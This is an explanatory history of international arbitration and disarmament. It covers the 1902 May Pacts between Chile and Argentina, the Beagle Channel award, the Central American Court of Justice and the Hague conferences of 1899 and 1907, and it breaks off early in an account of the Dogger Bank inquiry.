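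Guyana refused to negotiate and promised to abide by the judgment, according to *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (Jamaica Observer, 2026). As of November 21, the court had still not set a date for its ruling (Silva, 2026, *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court*), though Guyana's foreign minister thought it could come in the first quarter of 2027.

If the court upholds the award, Guyana will keep the boundary it already administers, and Venezuela will have to decide whether to act on its refusal. If the court finds the award void, the boundary will be open again, as Venezuela's own foreign minister told its congress in 1966, and Venezuela will not automatically get the land. Somebody will have to work out from Dutch and Spanish records where the boundary should run.

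## How did Chile and Argentina use arbitration to end a naval race?

In May 1902 Chile and Argentina agreed to give up the warships they had on order, reduce their fleets, and let the British government decide nearly every future dispute between them. Britain was already arbitrating their border in the southern Andes. That November it drew a line between the two claims, and both countries accepted it. The naval limits ended in 1908, when Argentina wanted to keep up with Brazil. The arbitration treaty lasted until the 1970s, but Argentina rejected the last award under it.

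### Borders inherited from Spain

When Spain's American colonies became independent, most agreed to keep the empire's administrative borders, usually as they stood in 1810. This avoided a scramble for land, but Spanish officials had rarely surveyed the empty country between provinces, so two states could accept the rule and still disagree about a huge area. Chile and Argentina adopted the rule in a treaty ratified in 1856, and promised to submit anything they could not settle to "the arbitration of a friendly nation".

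Latin American governments often chose a foreign head of state as arbitrator. American presidents decided Argentina's borders with Paraguay in 1878 and with Brazil in 1895. They ruled against Argentina both times, and Argentina complied with both decisions.

Some governments wanted a general duty to arbitrate. In January 1902, at a Pan-American conference in Mexico City, nine states, including Argentina, Peru and Bolivia, signed a treaty of compulsory arbitration. It covered existing and future disputes, except those affecting independence or national honour. Chile refused to sign. It had defeated Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884) and taken Bolivia's coast and Peru's nitrate province. It still held Tacna and Arica, two Peruvian provinces whose people were supposed to choose their country in a vote that had never taken place. Chile did not want a foreign judge to reopen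 any of this. Its delegates would accept arbitration only case by case, with each state deciding for itself whether a dispute touched its honour or vital interests.

### Highest peaks or watershed?

An 1881 treaty set the border between Chile and Argentina along the "most elevated crests" of the Andes "that may divide the waters". In the north the highest peaks and the watershed mostly coincide. South of about 41 degrees they often don't, because some rivers rise near the Argentine plains and cut west through the mountains to the Pacific. Argentina claimed a line along the peaks and Chile claimed the watershed, which in places lay far to the east. The disputed area was about 94,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Hungary.

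An 1893 protocol gave Argentina "parts of rivers" east of the crests. This supported Argentina's reading, because a border along the watershed would never cross a river. But the protocol also repeated the old phrase about dividing the waters. In 1896 the two governments agreed that Britain would decide if their experts could not. The experts failed to agree in 1898, and both countries prepared for war before they sent the case to London.

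Chile and Argentina were buying warships. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, cites estimates that Argentina's navy was half the size of Chile's in 1895 and had caught up by 1898. In 1900 Argentina's president, Julio Roca, said his country would buy two ships for every one Chile bought. Argentina ordered two armoured cruisers from Genoa. In January 1902 Chile's Congress secretly authorized £3 million for new ships, and a month later the government ordered two battleships of 11,800 tons from British yards. Argentina then considered ordering two of 16,000 tons. By Lacoste's count, Chile had 33 kilograms of warship per inhabitant, Britain 26 and Argentina 22.

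Lacoste calculates that Argentina would have been stronger at sea in 1903, when its cruisers were due, but that Chile would have been stronger in 1904, when its battleships were due. Argentina therefore had a reason to fight before Chile's battleships arrived. Police raids and other incidents in the disputed valleys gave either side a pretext, and by the end of 1901 many people expected war.

### Creditors and British mediation

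Neither country could afford the naval race. Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, describes how Chile's finance minister sought a loan in Europe in 1898 and was refused everywhere. In March 1902, Barings and Rothschilds, London banks that were strong in Buenos Aires and Santiago respectively, pressed the British government to stop the naval purchases because they feared that both countries would default. British diplomats in the two capitals then helped to broker a settlement.

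Garay considers British support and the lack of credit decisive. Both were important, but Chile had ordered its battleships four years after Europe's lenders turned it away. A shortage of money gave both governments a reason to stop, but it didn't give either one a safe way to stop first.

### The Pactos de Mayo

The Chilean foreign minister, José Francisco Vergara Donoso, and the Argentine minister in Santiago, José Antonio Terry, signed the Pactos de Mayo, or May Pacts, on May 28, 1902. The Chilean politician Julio Zegers reprinted and defended the texts in *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina* (1902).

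In the first document, a political declaration, Argentina stated that it did not interfere in other countries' affairs and had no plans to expand. Chile also said it had no plans to expand, except into territory it might gain under existing or later treaties. In practice, Argentina was promising not to help Peru and Bolivia recover the territory they had lost.

The second was a general arbitration treaty, with Britain as the permanent arbitrator and Switzerland as the substitute if either country broke off relations with Britain. It covered all disputes except those that affected either country's constitution, and it had no vital-interests exception. If the parties could not agree on a compromis, either one could ask the arbitrator to write it. They could not reopen matters they had already settled, except to dispute whether a settlement was valid, what it meant or whether both sides had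 carried it out. The treaty ran for ten years and renewed itself unless one side gave notice.

The naval convention came next. The two governments agreed to:

- give up the ships they had under construction and buy no more for the time being;
- reduce their fleets within a year to a "discreta equivalencia", or reasonable balance;
- give eighteen months' notice before any increase in the next five years;
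- sell no ships to a country that had a dispute with either of them.

Lacoste notes that Chile's new battleships were due eighteen months after the order, so the notice period gave the other side about enough time to respond. In letters exchanged the same day, the governments agreed that the arbitrator would decide what counted as a reasonable balance if they could not. In a fourth document, they asked Britain to mark the Andean border on the ground after making its award.

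Both sides soon wanted reassurance, so on July 10 the ministers signed a further act. It stated that Argentina could not use arbitration to question how Chile carried out its existing treaties, and it let either country reach the balance by disarming ships instead of selling them.

Five Chilean deputies published a manifesto against the pacts. They complained that Chile had just rejected compulsory arbitration in front of the whole continent, and that a foreign king would now control the size of its navy. They estimated that Argentina's fleet had more than twice the offensive power of Chile's. They asked how the two fleets could become equal if Chile had two ships to Argentina's four and was barred from buying more, while Argentina did not have to sell any.

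Zegers answered that Chile had refused at Mexico City to arbitrate old disputes with everyone, which was different from promising to arbitrate with one neighbour. That distinction is fair, especially after the act of July 10. He also pointed out that without the convention Argentina would get its own new ships and perhaps two more. His claim that he knew of no country that had resisted an award was weaker, since the United States had resisted one over Maine in 1832.

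*La Prensa*, a large Buenos Aires newspaper, accused Chile's diplomats of drugging Argentina's diplomats into giving up Argentina's naval lead. Chile's lower house approved the arbitration treaty by 59 votes to 7 and the naval convention by 53 to 13.

### What happened to the ships

In January 1903 the two governments agreed on the details.

| Ships | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitución* and *Libertad*, battleships under construction | Chile | Sold to Britain |
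| *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, armoured cruisers under construction | Argentina | Sold to Japan |
| *Capitán Prat*, battleship in service | Chile | Disarmed |
| *Garibaldi* and *Pueyrredón*, armoured cruisers in service | Argentina | Disarmed |
| Two larger battleships | Argentina | Never built |

Chile had some trouble finding a buyer for the two battleships, which had cost about £2.2 million. In March 1903 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would let a rival acquire them. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, replied that the Admiralty thought them unsuitable (Hansard, 1903). But Britain bought them that December, as Russia and Japan moved towards war.

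Historians disagree about which country ended up stronger. The encyclopedia entry *May Pacts (1902)* describes the result as rough parity, while Garay thinks the pacts confirmed Argentina's superiority. Argentina disarmed two ships and Chile one of about the same size, which suggests both governments believed Argentina had been stronger.

### The award of November 1902

The British government had appointed a tribunal of three: Lord Macnaghten, a senior judge; Major-General Sir John Ardagh; and Colonel Sir Thomas Holdich, who had spent much of his career surveying frontiers. After studying volumes of maps, arguments and photographs from both sides, they decided that someone had to see the disputed territory. Holdich went to South America in 1902 with a staff of surveyors and visited the parts that were accessible. Welsh settlers in one valley told him they wanted to stay in Argentina.

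The tribunal concluded in its report, printed in the United Nations' *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case (Argentina, Chile)* (1902), that the treaties did not fit the geography and that both readings were possible. The arbitrators therefore looked for the line between the two claims that best matched the treaties' intended meaning. King Edward VII issued the award on November 20.

The line followed ridges for much of its length but crossed several rivers at points the tribunal chose. Argentina got the upper valleys of four of these rivers, including the Welsh settlement, and Chile got the lower valleys. The line also divided three large lakes between the two countries. Chile received nearly all of the Aisén basin, although the peak line would have given much of it to Argentina. By the usual count, Chile got about 54,000 square kilometres of the disputed area and Argentina about 40,000.

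Neither country objected to the compromise, whereas the United States had objected to the Dutch king's line. Both had ratified the May Pacts in September, two months before they knew where the border would run, so rejecting the award would also have put the naval agreement at risk. British officers went out early in 1903 to place the boundary markers, as both sides had requested.

### Why each agreement helped the other

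A country that lost land in the award had less to fear if its neighbour could not build a bigger fleet and then demand more. It was also easier to give up warships when the dispute most likely to cause a war was a few months from being decided. If the two governments disagreed about the balance between their fleets, they already had an arbitrator to settle the matter. Either agreement might have passed alone, but its critics would have had a stronger case.

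The political declaration may have been just as important. Chile had feared that Argentina would join Peru and Bolivia against it, and now it had Argentina's written promise to stay out. This peace hurt Peru and Bolivia. Bolivia formally gave up its coast in 1904, when it no longer had much hope of Argentine help.

Like the Paris fur-seal rules, the naval limits did not bind other countries. Brazil began a large naval programme in 1904 and later ordered dreadnoughts, a new and much more powerful type of battleship. Garay reports that Argentina ended the limits in 1908 so it could compete. Two years later it ordered its own dreadnoughts, and Chile followed.

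### The Beagle Channel award

The arbitration treaty lasted longer than the naval convention. In 1966 Queen Elizabeth II settled a disagreement over how to read part of the 1902 boundary line (United Nations, *Argentine-Chile Frontier Case*). A harder case followed over Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near Cape Horn. The 1881 treaty had given Chile the islands south of the channel, but the governments disagreed about where the channel ran.

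Argentina did not want Britain to decide, partly because it had its own dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Under an arbitration agreement of July 1971, five judges of the International Court of Justice heard the case instead, and Britain could only approve or reject their decision. In May 1977 Chile and Argentina learned that the judges had awarded all three islands to Chile. The two governments had nine months to carry out the decision.

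The islands had few inhabitants, but the sea around them was valuable. In July 1977 Chile claimed waters stretching 200 miles east of them, according to the law review article *Beagle Channel Affair*. Argentines had long understood the protocol of 1893 to mean that Chile belonged in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic, and this claim reached well into the Atlantic. Keesing's (1978), a news digest, reports that Argentina also feared for its access to Antarctica.

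The two presidents met on January 19, 1978, without success. Six days later Argentina declared the award void. In its *Declaration of Nullity* (1978), the government accused the judges of distorting its arguments, ruling on islands outside the case and making errors of history and geography. The charge about the islands, if true, would have been a ground for nullity, but most of the others were only about how the judges had weighed the evidence.

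In December 1978 Argentina's military government came within hours of invading, then accepted an envoy from Pope John Paul II. In January 1979 both countries asked the Vatican to mediate. The pope's proposal of December 1980 left the islands to Chile but offered Argentina a share in the surrounding waters. Chile accepted within a month. Argentina raised serious objections and in January 1982 announced it was ending the treaty that had replaced the 1902 treaty, according to Laudy's chronology.

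Argentina then lost the Falklands War, and its military government fell. An elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983, and Argentina and Chile signed a treaty in November 1984. Chile kept the three islands, and Argentina got most of the sea to the east.

The mediator could trade water for land, which the judges had no authority to do. But he had been offering much the same bargain since 1980, and Argentina accepted it only after a military defeat and a change of government. The award also shaped the result, because the final treaty kept the judges' decision on who owned the islands.

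### Central America's compulsory court

Five small countries went further than Chile and Argentina. In December 1907 Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua agreed in Washington to create the Central American Court of Justice, which opened in Costa Rica the next year. Each country's legislature chose one of the court's five judges. It could hear any dispute between the five states that their foreign ministries had failed to settle, with no exception for honour or vital interests. Individuals could also sue a government other than their own.

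In the court's first case, in 1908, Honduras accused Guatemala and El Salvador of helping rebels against it. The judges ordered all sides to hold back their forces and later dismissed the claim, and the region avoided a war. Individuals brought five cases over the years and won none.

The cases that led to the court's end involved the United States. In a 1914 treaty, Nicaragua sold the United States the right to build a canal and to build a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca for $3 million. Costa Rica objected that the canal would affect a river in which it had rights, and El Salvador objected that the gulf belonged jointly to the countries around it. In 1916 and 1917 the court ruled that Nicaragua had violated both countries' rights. It did not declare the treaty void, because the United States was not a party to the cases.

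Nicaragua ignored both judgments. Its government depended on the American marines who had been in the country since 1912, so it had little reason to give up the treaty. The United States had sponsored the court in 1907 but did nothing to support it now. Nicaragua gave notice that it would leave, and in March 1918 the court's ten-year term ran out without renewal.

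## What did the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 create, and what did they reject?

The Hague conferences created the Permanent Court of Arbitration in 1899 and a limit on using force to collect debts in 1907. Both conferences rejected a worldwide general duty to arbitrate, though a few neighbouring countries in Latin America accepted one among themselves in these years. In 1907 the delegates designed a court with permanent judges but could not agree on how to appoint them.

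### The Tsar's invitation

On August 24, 1898, the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, gave foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a note from Tsar Nicholas II proposing a conference on the growth of armaments. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908) traces the note to a shortage of money. Russia's artillery was out of date, and that summer the finance minister, a leading general and Muravyov were looking for a way to avoid paying for new guns.

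Hull, an American historian who covered the second conference as a journalist, still thought Tsar Nicholas sincere. Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, reports that Nicholas took a real interest in the work of Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued that war was becoming useless for pursuing national interests. She adds that some historians see the proposal mainly as an attempt to avoid having to keep pace with Britain and Germany in armaments. The two motives are compatible, since a ruler who cannot afford an arms race has good reason to want it to end.

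Russia sent out a longer programme in January 1899. Four of its eight subjects were about limiting weapons, three were about the laws of war, and the last was the peaceful settlement of disputes. Delegates from 26 states, 20 of them European, met at The Hague on May 18.

The conferences made almost no progress on arms limitation, the Tsar's main subject. Russia proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies, and a German officer answered that military spending was not crushing his country. The United States had accepted the invitation without any interest in reducing its own forces, according to the reference site American Foreign Relations. The delegates agreed only that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable", but they did ban gas shells, expanding bullets and, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons.

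After that failure, many delegates feared going home with nothing to show. Count Nigra of Italy warned that the public would be bitterly disappointed if the conference refused to create a tribunal. Frederick Holls, the American delegation's secretary, said that without one "we shall have done nothing whatever". He was exaggerating, because the conference also wrote rules for war on land, which Baker considers the greatest legacy of the two meetings. But arbitration was the only means of preventing war on which a substantial agreement still looked possible.

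### Three plans for a court

Russia brought a code of procedure for arbitrators and a list of subjects for compulsory arbitration, but no plan for a court. On May 26, Sir Julian Pauncefote, the head of the British delegation, who had helped negotiate the terms of the Venezuelan arbitration, proposed a permanent tribunal. Russia and the United States then produced their own plans.

| Plan | Who would name the judges | What they would form |
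|---|---|---|
| Russian | Five governments, one judge each | A small group always ready to arbitrate |
| British | Every government, two jurists each | A list from which the parties to a dispute would choose |
| American | The highest court in each country | A permanent tribunal modeled on the US Supreme Court |

The British plan, proposed by Pauncefote, required the least of governments. They would not have to accept any particular judge, and nobody could bring them before the tribunal without their consent. The Americans saw little chance that their own plan would be adopted, so they supported the British one. They kept pressing for national courts to choose the judges, to keep politics out of the appointments, but other delegations did not want to give their judiciaries that power.

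### What Germany objected to, and what it got

Philipp Zorn, a law professor and the German delegate on the drafting committee, personally liked the idea of an international tribunal, but his government did not. He argued that states should first gain experience with occasional tribunals, and that a permanent court had not been in the programme the states had accepted. He also suspected that a court set up as an experiment would soon become "altogether permanent".

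Count Münster, who led the German delegation, privately gave the American delegate Andrew White a blunter reason. He said Germany could mobilize its army in ten days, faster than any rival, and arbitration would give the others time to catch up. That was a real military concern, but it applied much more to compulsory arbitration than to Pauncefote's plan for a voluntary court, which a government could decline to use if it wanted to mobilize.

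In June the committee paused for nine days while Zorn and Holls went to Berlin. They explained the details to the chancellor, Prince Hohenlohe, and the foreign minister, Bernhard von Bülow, who consulted the emperor and agreed to the court. Zorn reported that Germany had accepted it "solely by reason of the latitude" governments would have in picking arbitrators from a list.

Germany rejected Russia's list of disputes that would go to compulsory arbitration. The list covered certain money claims and disputes over treaties on practical matters such as the post, railways, copyright, sanitary rules and vine pests. The committee had approved a version of it on first reading. On July 4 Zorn, for Germany, asked the committee to delete the whole article, saying that Germany had already conceded a lot by accepting the court. Martens, for Russia, offered to cut the list to four subjects that Germany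 already arbitrated under its own treaties. Zorn refused, and the committee gave up the list.

The Germans also won some smaller changes. Each government could name four people to the court instead of two, so that its choices could include diplomats and officers as well as lawyers, though several delegations feared that a longer list would have less authority. Zorn insisted that the head of the court's office remain a secretary, but he failed to get the word "court" replaced with "list of arbitrators".

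American Foreign Relations describes the final plan as somewhat weaker than the British and Russian originals. It differed little from the British plan, because Pauncefote had never proposed a court that could summon anyone. Léon Bourgeois, the leading French delegate, had also said France would support the court only if states were free to use or ignore it. The main concession to Germany was therefore dropping the list of disputes that states would have been required to arbitrate.

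The delegates replaced it with two articles that imposed no obligations. One praised arbitration as the most effective and fairest way to settle legal disputes that diplomacy had failed to settle. The other reserved states' existing right to sign further arbitration treaties.

### How the Permanent Court of Arbitration worked

The *Convention (I) for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, dated July 29, 1899, set out the design of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA). Each state could name up to four people with a known competence in international law and "the highest moral reputation" for renewable six-year terms. Two states could choose the same person. Everyone named went on a single list as a member of the court, but the members never met as a group.

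Two states using the court chose a tribunal from the list for their dispute. If they could not agree on its members, the 1899 procedure was nearly the same as the 1907 one, but the 1899 rules let each state appoint two of its own citizens as arbitrators and had no lottery to settle a deadlock over the umpire. States could also ignore the list and set up their own tribunal.

The International Bureau, an office at The Hague, kept the archives, passed messages between the parties and provided rooms and staff. States promised to send it copies of their arbitration agreements and awards. A council of the foreign diplomats accredited to the Netherlands, chaired by the Dutch foreign minister, supervised the bureau and its budget. The member states split the costs by the formula they already used for the international postal union.

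The PCA's arrangements were modest. Martens recalled that when he and his colleagues came to The Hague to arbitrate a dispute over Venezuela's debts, they found no money even for paper. In 1907 the Dutch jurist Tobias Asser called the PCA "the phantom of a court". Joseph Choate, who led the American delegation that year, pointed out that the court had received four cases in eight years and that about two-thirds of its members had never served.

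These criticisms were accurate but slightly unfair. The PCA could not make governments arbitrate, but it gave those that were willing a set of rules, an address and a list of potential arbitrators, so they no longer had to start from nothing. Honduras and Nicaragua, for example, had lost years trying to keep a third arbitrator in place.

### The duty to remind

A government in a dispute might be willing to arbitrate but afraid that proposing it would look weak. The French delegation tried to deal with this problem through Article 27, under which the signatories considered it their duty to remind others in a serious dispute that the court was open to them. The disputants had to treat the reminder as a friendly act.

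France had first wanted the head of the bureau to deliver these reminders at a government's request. The committee rejected this by five votes to three, partly because a badly timed message could make a quarrel worse. That left the duty to governments in general, so no particular government had to act.

Serbia and other Balkan states objected for a different reason. They expected the great powers to use the article to lecture small states, which could never do the same in return. Bourgeois persuaded them to accept it by arguing in a speech that courts protect the weak more than the strong.

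The article also divided the Americans. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval historian, warned his fellow delegates that it could conflict with the Monroe Doctrine. The delegation signed the convention only after reading out a declaration, which the United States attached as a reservation. Under this reservation, nothing in the convention required the country to entangle itself in the politics of foreign states or to give up "its traditional attitude toward purely American questions". This made the article much less useful in dealing with one of the strongest neutral states, because the United States could stay silent about a European crisis and resist European advice about an American one.

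In 1907 the Austro-Hungarian delegate Kajetan von Mérey said that no government had ever used the article, because none wanted to put a finger "between the anvil and the hammer". Choate had said earlier in the conference that the article's principle had helped prevent wars in South America, but he gave no examples. Even its French supporters admitted that the article had done little.

The second conference added a more practical rule, under which either party to a dispute could tell the bureau that it was ready to arbitrate, and the bureau would immediately inform the other. Thirty-four delegations voted for the rule, and seven, including Germany, Austria-Hungary and Japan, voted against it.

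### The list of 1907

In 1904, U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt proposed a second conference, but the Russo-Japanese War and then a Pan-American meeting delayed it. It opened on June 15, 1907. This time 44 states took part, including most of Latin America, which the United States had asked Russia to invite.

Compulsory arbitration came up again in two forms. The Americans proposed a general duty to arbitrate legal disputes, especially those over the meaning of treaties, unless a state decided for itself that its vital interests were at stake. Portugal and Britain proposed a list of subjects on which states would have to arbitrate without that exception.

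A committee of 18 delegations voted on 24 subjects, and only eight got a majority:

- free care for sick foreigners who could not pay;
- the protection of workers;
- preventing collisions at sea;
- weights and measures;
- measuring the capacity of ships;
- the wages and estates of dead sailors;
- the amount of damages, when the state concerned had already admitted responsibility;
- copyright.

The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) called the subjects on the proposed list "extremely unimportant". Supporters deliberately began with matters where no government would mind losing. They wanted to establish the duty to arbitrate and hoped to extend it later. The Argentine jurist Luis Drago compared the items to the first shoots of a sapling, which looked worthless but could not be crushed without killing the tree.

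### The German case against a world treaty

Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the chief German delegate, said that his government, unlike in 1899, now accepted compulsory arbitration in principle and had signed arbitration treaties with Britain and the United States. But it would accept an obligation to arbitrate only with countries it chose individually.

Marschall argued that two governments making a treaty know their shared geography, trade and history, so they can roughly foresee what they may have to arbitrate. With more than forty governments, nobody could foresee this, and the wording would have to be vague. Disputes over what the treaty covered might then be worse than the original ones. His colleague Johannes Kriege added that a duty to arbitrate with an exception for vital interests was compulsory in name only.

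The Germans also raised practical problems. If two members of a postal treaty arbitrated its meaning, would the award bind all the other members? If an award required a new law and parliament refused to pass it, who would carry out the award? What would happen if an award contradicted a national court's earlier ruling on the same treaty? The committee sent each question to a smaller group but never found answers that satisfied everyone.

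Choate asked why a nation that could agree with twenty others separately could not agree with forty together. He teased Marschall for admiring arbitration from a distance and rejecting it when it came near. Sir Edward Fry of Britain had a better reply, which was that Marschall's criticism would make Germany's 1904 treaty with Britain equally useless.

Fry was right that the vital-interests exception weakened separate treaties as much as a general one. Marschall's stronger argument was that a worldwide duty to arbitrate was harder to predict. A government could refuse a separate treaty with a neighbour it distrusted, but under a world treaty it would owe that duty to every member.

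The full commission, in which all 44 delegations could vote, reached these results in October. The first three come from Hull, who counts votes against and abstentions together.

| Proposal | For | Against or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrate legal disputes, with the vital-interests exception | 35 | 9 |
| Arbitrate some list of subjects without exceptions | 33 | 11 |
| Arbitrate the subjects actually proposed, without exceptions | 31 | 13 |
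| The draft treaty as a whole | 32 | 12 |

Nearly three-quarters of the delegations supported the draft, but the conference required unanimity on important questions. Mérey argued that a majority could not overrule a minority because the conference was a diplomatic meeting, not a parliament. Choate objected strongly, but the delegates settled on a declaration instead of the draft. They unanimously accepted the principle of compulsory arbitration and stated that some disputes, particularly over the meaning of treaties, were suitable for it "without any restriction", but they did not promise to arbitrate anything. Japan and Turkey abstained, as did the United States, because Choate thought the declaration gave away what the majority had won.

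### A court without judges

The Americans also revived the idea of a standing court, which they had given up in 1899. Choate and the lawyer James Brown Scott proposed a Court of Arbitral Justice alongside the PCA. The same judges would hear one case after another and follow their own earlier decisions, so that they could develop a consistent body of law, which tribunals chosen separately for each dispute could hardly do.

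This time Germany supported a truly permanent court. Marschall called it the most important reform the conference was considering, and Germany and Britain joined the Americans in sponsoring the draft. The court suited his policy because each government could still choose whether to use it.

The number of judges was the problem. Scott argued that 45 judges, one for each state, would be an assembly and not a court. The Americans wanted 17. Each state would appoint a judge, but those from the eight great powers would sit for the full twelve-year term. The others would sit in turn for one, two, four or ten years, depending on their country's population, language and legal system.

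Ruy Barbosa of Brazil led the opposition. He held that sovereign states were equal in law and that a court of law, especially, could not rank them. At one point he suggested that states take turns in alphabetical order, with 15 judges sitting for four years at a time. This would have treated states equally, but at times the court would have had hardly any judges from the great powers, which would then have been unlikely to send it serious disputes.

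Auguste Beernaert of Belgium asked how nations could trust a court on which they had no judge. The 1899 award in the Venezuelan case, which no Venezuelan had helped to decide, gave small states some reason to worry. Choate then proposed letting all the states elect 15 judges, with one vote per state, but the committee rejected that too.

The delegates drafted 35 articles on the court's salaries, sessions and procedure, but none on how to appoint its judges. Some of them compared the draft to a locked door without a key. The conference voted 38 to none, with six abstentions, to recommend that governments adopt the draft once they had agreed on how to choose the judges.

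The states did not agree on how to choose judges before the war. The 1920 statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice solved the problem by requiring candidates to win a majority in separate votes of the League of Nations' Assembly, where every member had one vote, and its Council, where the great powers had permanent seats.

### The Prize Court

The delegates did agree on an International Prize Court to hear appeals over ships and cargoes captured in war. A captor's own courts decided whether each capture was lawful, as British courts had done with American ships in the 1790s. Marschall argued that such courts could not be fully impartial, because their government profited from a capture. An international court would also spare that government from defending its judges' decisions in diplomatic quarrels.

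Germany and Britain each proposed such a court on the first working day of the conference, but with different rules. Britain wanted to let only neutral governments appeal, and only after the captor's highest court had ruled. Germany wanted to let shipowners, including those from the countries at war, appeal after the first ruling. Under the compromise, owners could bring some cases unless their own governments forbade it, and national courts could hear a case at most twice before it could go to the international court.

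The Prize Court was to have 15 judges. Those from the eight great powers would always sit, and the rest would take turns. The small states had rejected much the same system for the other court. Brazil opposed it here too, but most small states accepted it, probably because the court had a narrow task and would mainly restrain the large navies.

The Prize Court never opened. Baker gives several reasons, including differences between national laws on capture, the reluctance of captor states to let outsiders overrule their courts, and possible conflicts with national constitutions. Japan had warned in 1907 that it could not support the court until governments agreed on the law it would apply. Naval powers wrote a code of that law in London in 1909, but in 1911 the House of Lords rejected the bill that would have let Britain take part.

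Germany's position was also a little inconsistent. As The Spectator noticed, Marschall opposed compulsory arbitration partly because a new tribunal would override established national courts, but the Prize Court would have overridden them too.

### Contract debts

The only compulsory element the conference adopted concerned debt collection. In the winter of 1902–1903, Britain, Germany and Italy had blockaded Venezuela to make it pay their citizens. Drago, then Argentina's foreign minister, responded with the principle that no European state should use force to collect an American state's public debt.

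General Horace Porter of the American delegation proposed a narrower rule. States would not use armed force to recover contract debts that another government owed to their citizens. But the ban would not apply if the debtor:

- refused an offer of arbitration or did not answer it;
- accepted the offer but then prevented agreement on a compromis;
- failed to carry out the award.

In effect, a creditor state had to offer arbitration before it could use force, and the debtor state had to accept the offer to stay protected from force. The tribunal would decide whether the debt was valid, how much the debtor owed, and when and how it had to pay.

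Porter argued that collecting debts by force was a bad deal even for strong states. Speculators bought a weak state's bonds cheaply and then expected their own country's navy to collect the full amount. He said the United States had once sent 19 warships to collect an American claim of about 450,000 francs, spent more than 12 million francs, and recovered nothing. He also cited 13 large claims that commissions and tribunals had examined over 60 years. They had awarded no more than 80 percent of the amount demanded on any of these claims, and less than 1 percent on some.

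Drago had serious objections to the resulting convention, though Baker treats it as an application of Drago's doctrine. He wanted creditors to go to the debtor's own courts first, and to rule out force over public bonds completely. Santiago Pérez Triana of Colombia pointed out that an award could not make a bankrupt country able to pay, so an honest debtor might still face an invasion. Barbosa, whose country relied on foreign loans, supported Porter. He argued that arbitration treaties always left force as a possibility, and that this one only made this explicit.

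Pérez Triana had found a weakness in the convention, although a tribunal could reduce the danger by giving a poor debtor more time to pay. Before 1907, a creditor could send warships based only on its own estimate of what it was owed. Under the convention it first had to offer arbitration, which was a considerable improvement for weak states.

The convention passed 39 to 0. Five states abstained, including Venezuela, and eight other Latin American states entered reservations based on Drago's objections. Germany and Austria-Hungary voted for it but denied that they were endorsing compulsory arbitration. Porter agreed to keep the convention separate from the main arbitration convention to reassure governments that feared a precedent.

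### Was Germany to blame?

The usual account is that Germany prevented compulsory arbitration. American Foreign Relations says more mildly that the Germans in particular opposed it and that little was possible without them. The usual account is largely correct for the 1899 list of subjects for compulsory arbitration, because the committee had agreed on the list before Zorn, a German delegate, asked it to delete the subjects.

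But other governments had already made the list harmless. The Russian draft exempted vital interests and honour from the general duty to arbitrate, and its list covered only minor subjects. An explanatory note, which *War and International Adjudication* (2000) discusses, said that universal compulsory arbitration was not feasible. In Russia's view, political treaties only recorded the balance of forces at a given moment, and states quarreled over them because they wanted to change the terms, not because they disagreed about what the terms meant.

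The United States insisted on removing international rivers, canals between oceans and monetary systems from the Russian list because the Senate would never have accepted them. Some members wanted to report the list to the conference anyway by majority vote, but Britain, the United States, Italy and Austria-Hungary refused to abandon unanimity.

Germany had more support in 1907. Austria-Hungary voted with it throughout, and the Austro-Hungarian delegate, Mérey, fought the draft as hard as Germany's Marschall did. Belgium, Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro, Romania, Switzerland and Turkey also voted against the treaty as a whole, while Italy, Japan and Luxembourg abstained. Only half of the eight great powers supported it. The Spectator had predicted that Japan would refuse any arrangement that stopped it from choosing its own treaty partners, which was also Germany's position.

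The supporters were also cautious. Of the 18 delegations on the committee, only France, Norway, the Netherlands, Portugal and Serbia voted for all 24 subjects. Only the Dominican Republic formally proposed universal arbitration without exceptions, and the committee decided unanimously that discussing the proposal was pointless. Alexander Nelidov, the Russian president of the conference, supported Mérey and Marschall on the need for unanimity.

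That rule gave Germany no power to stop the 32 willing states from signing a treaty among themselves. Fry pointed out during the debate that many of them were ready to do so, but they never did. A treaty without Germany and Austria-Hungary might have seemed pointless or looked like an alliance against them.

Germany co-sponsored the proposal for a standing court, which failed because the great powers and the small states could not agree on the judges.

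Germany deserves most of the blame for the failure to adopt compulsory arbitration in 1899, and a large share for the failure in 1907. If Germany had voted yes in 1907, Austria-Hungary and several smaller states might well have followed, and the world would have had a compulsory arbitration treaty seven years before the First World War. But that treaty would have covered a short list of technical subjects, plus a general duty to arbitrate that any government could escape by declaring its vital interests at stake. Britain, France, Russia and the United States all voted for the text, and under it they could still have refused to arbitrate any dispute serious enough to cause a war.

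## How did an inquiry into facts end the Dogger Bank crisis?

Early on October 22, 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea and killed two men. Britain, Japan's ally, prepared to stop the Russian fleet by force. Within a week the two governments agreed to let an international commission investigate. In February 1905 most of its five admirals found that the Russians had no good reason to open fire, but they phrased the report so that Russia could accept it, and Russia paid £65,000. Both governments had wanted to avoid a war, and the inquiry let them do so without appearing to give in.

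### What a commission of inquiry could do

The 1899 Hague conference had written rules for such inquiries, and its delegates had a recent example of why they might be useful. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor. American naval officers blamed a mine, Spanish officers blamed an accident inside the ship, and two months later the two countries were at war.

Under the *Convention (I) for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, two states that disagreed about facts could set up a commission by special agreement. The agreement would define what the commissioners were to examine and the extent of their powers. The commissioners had to hear both sides and report the facts without making an award.

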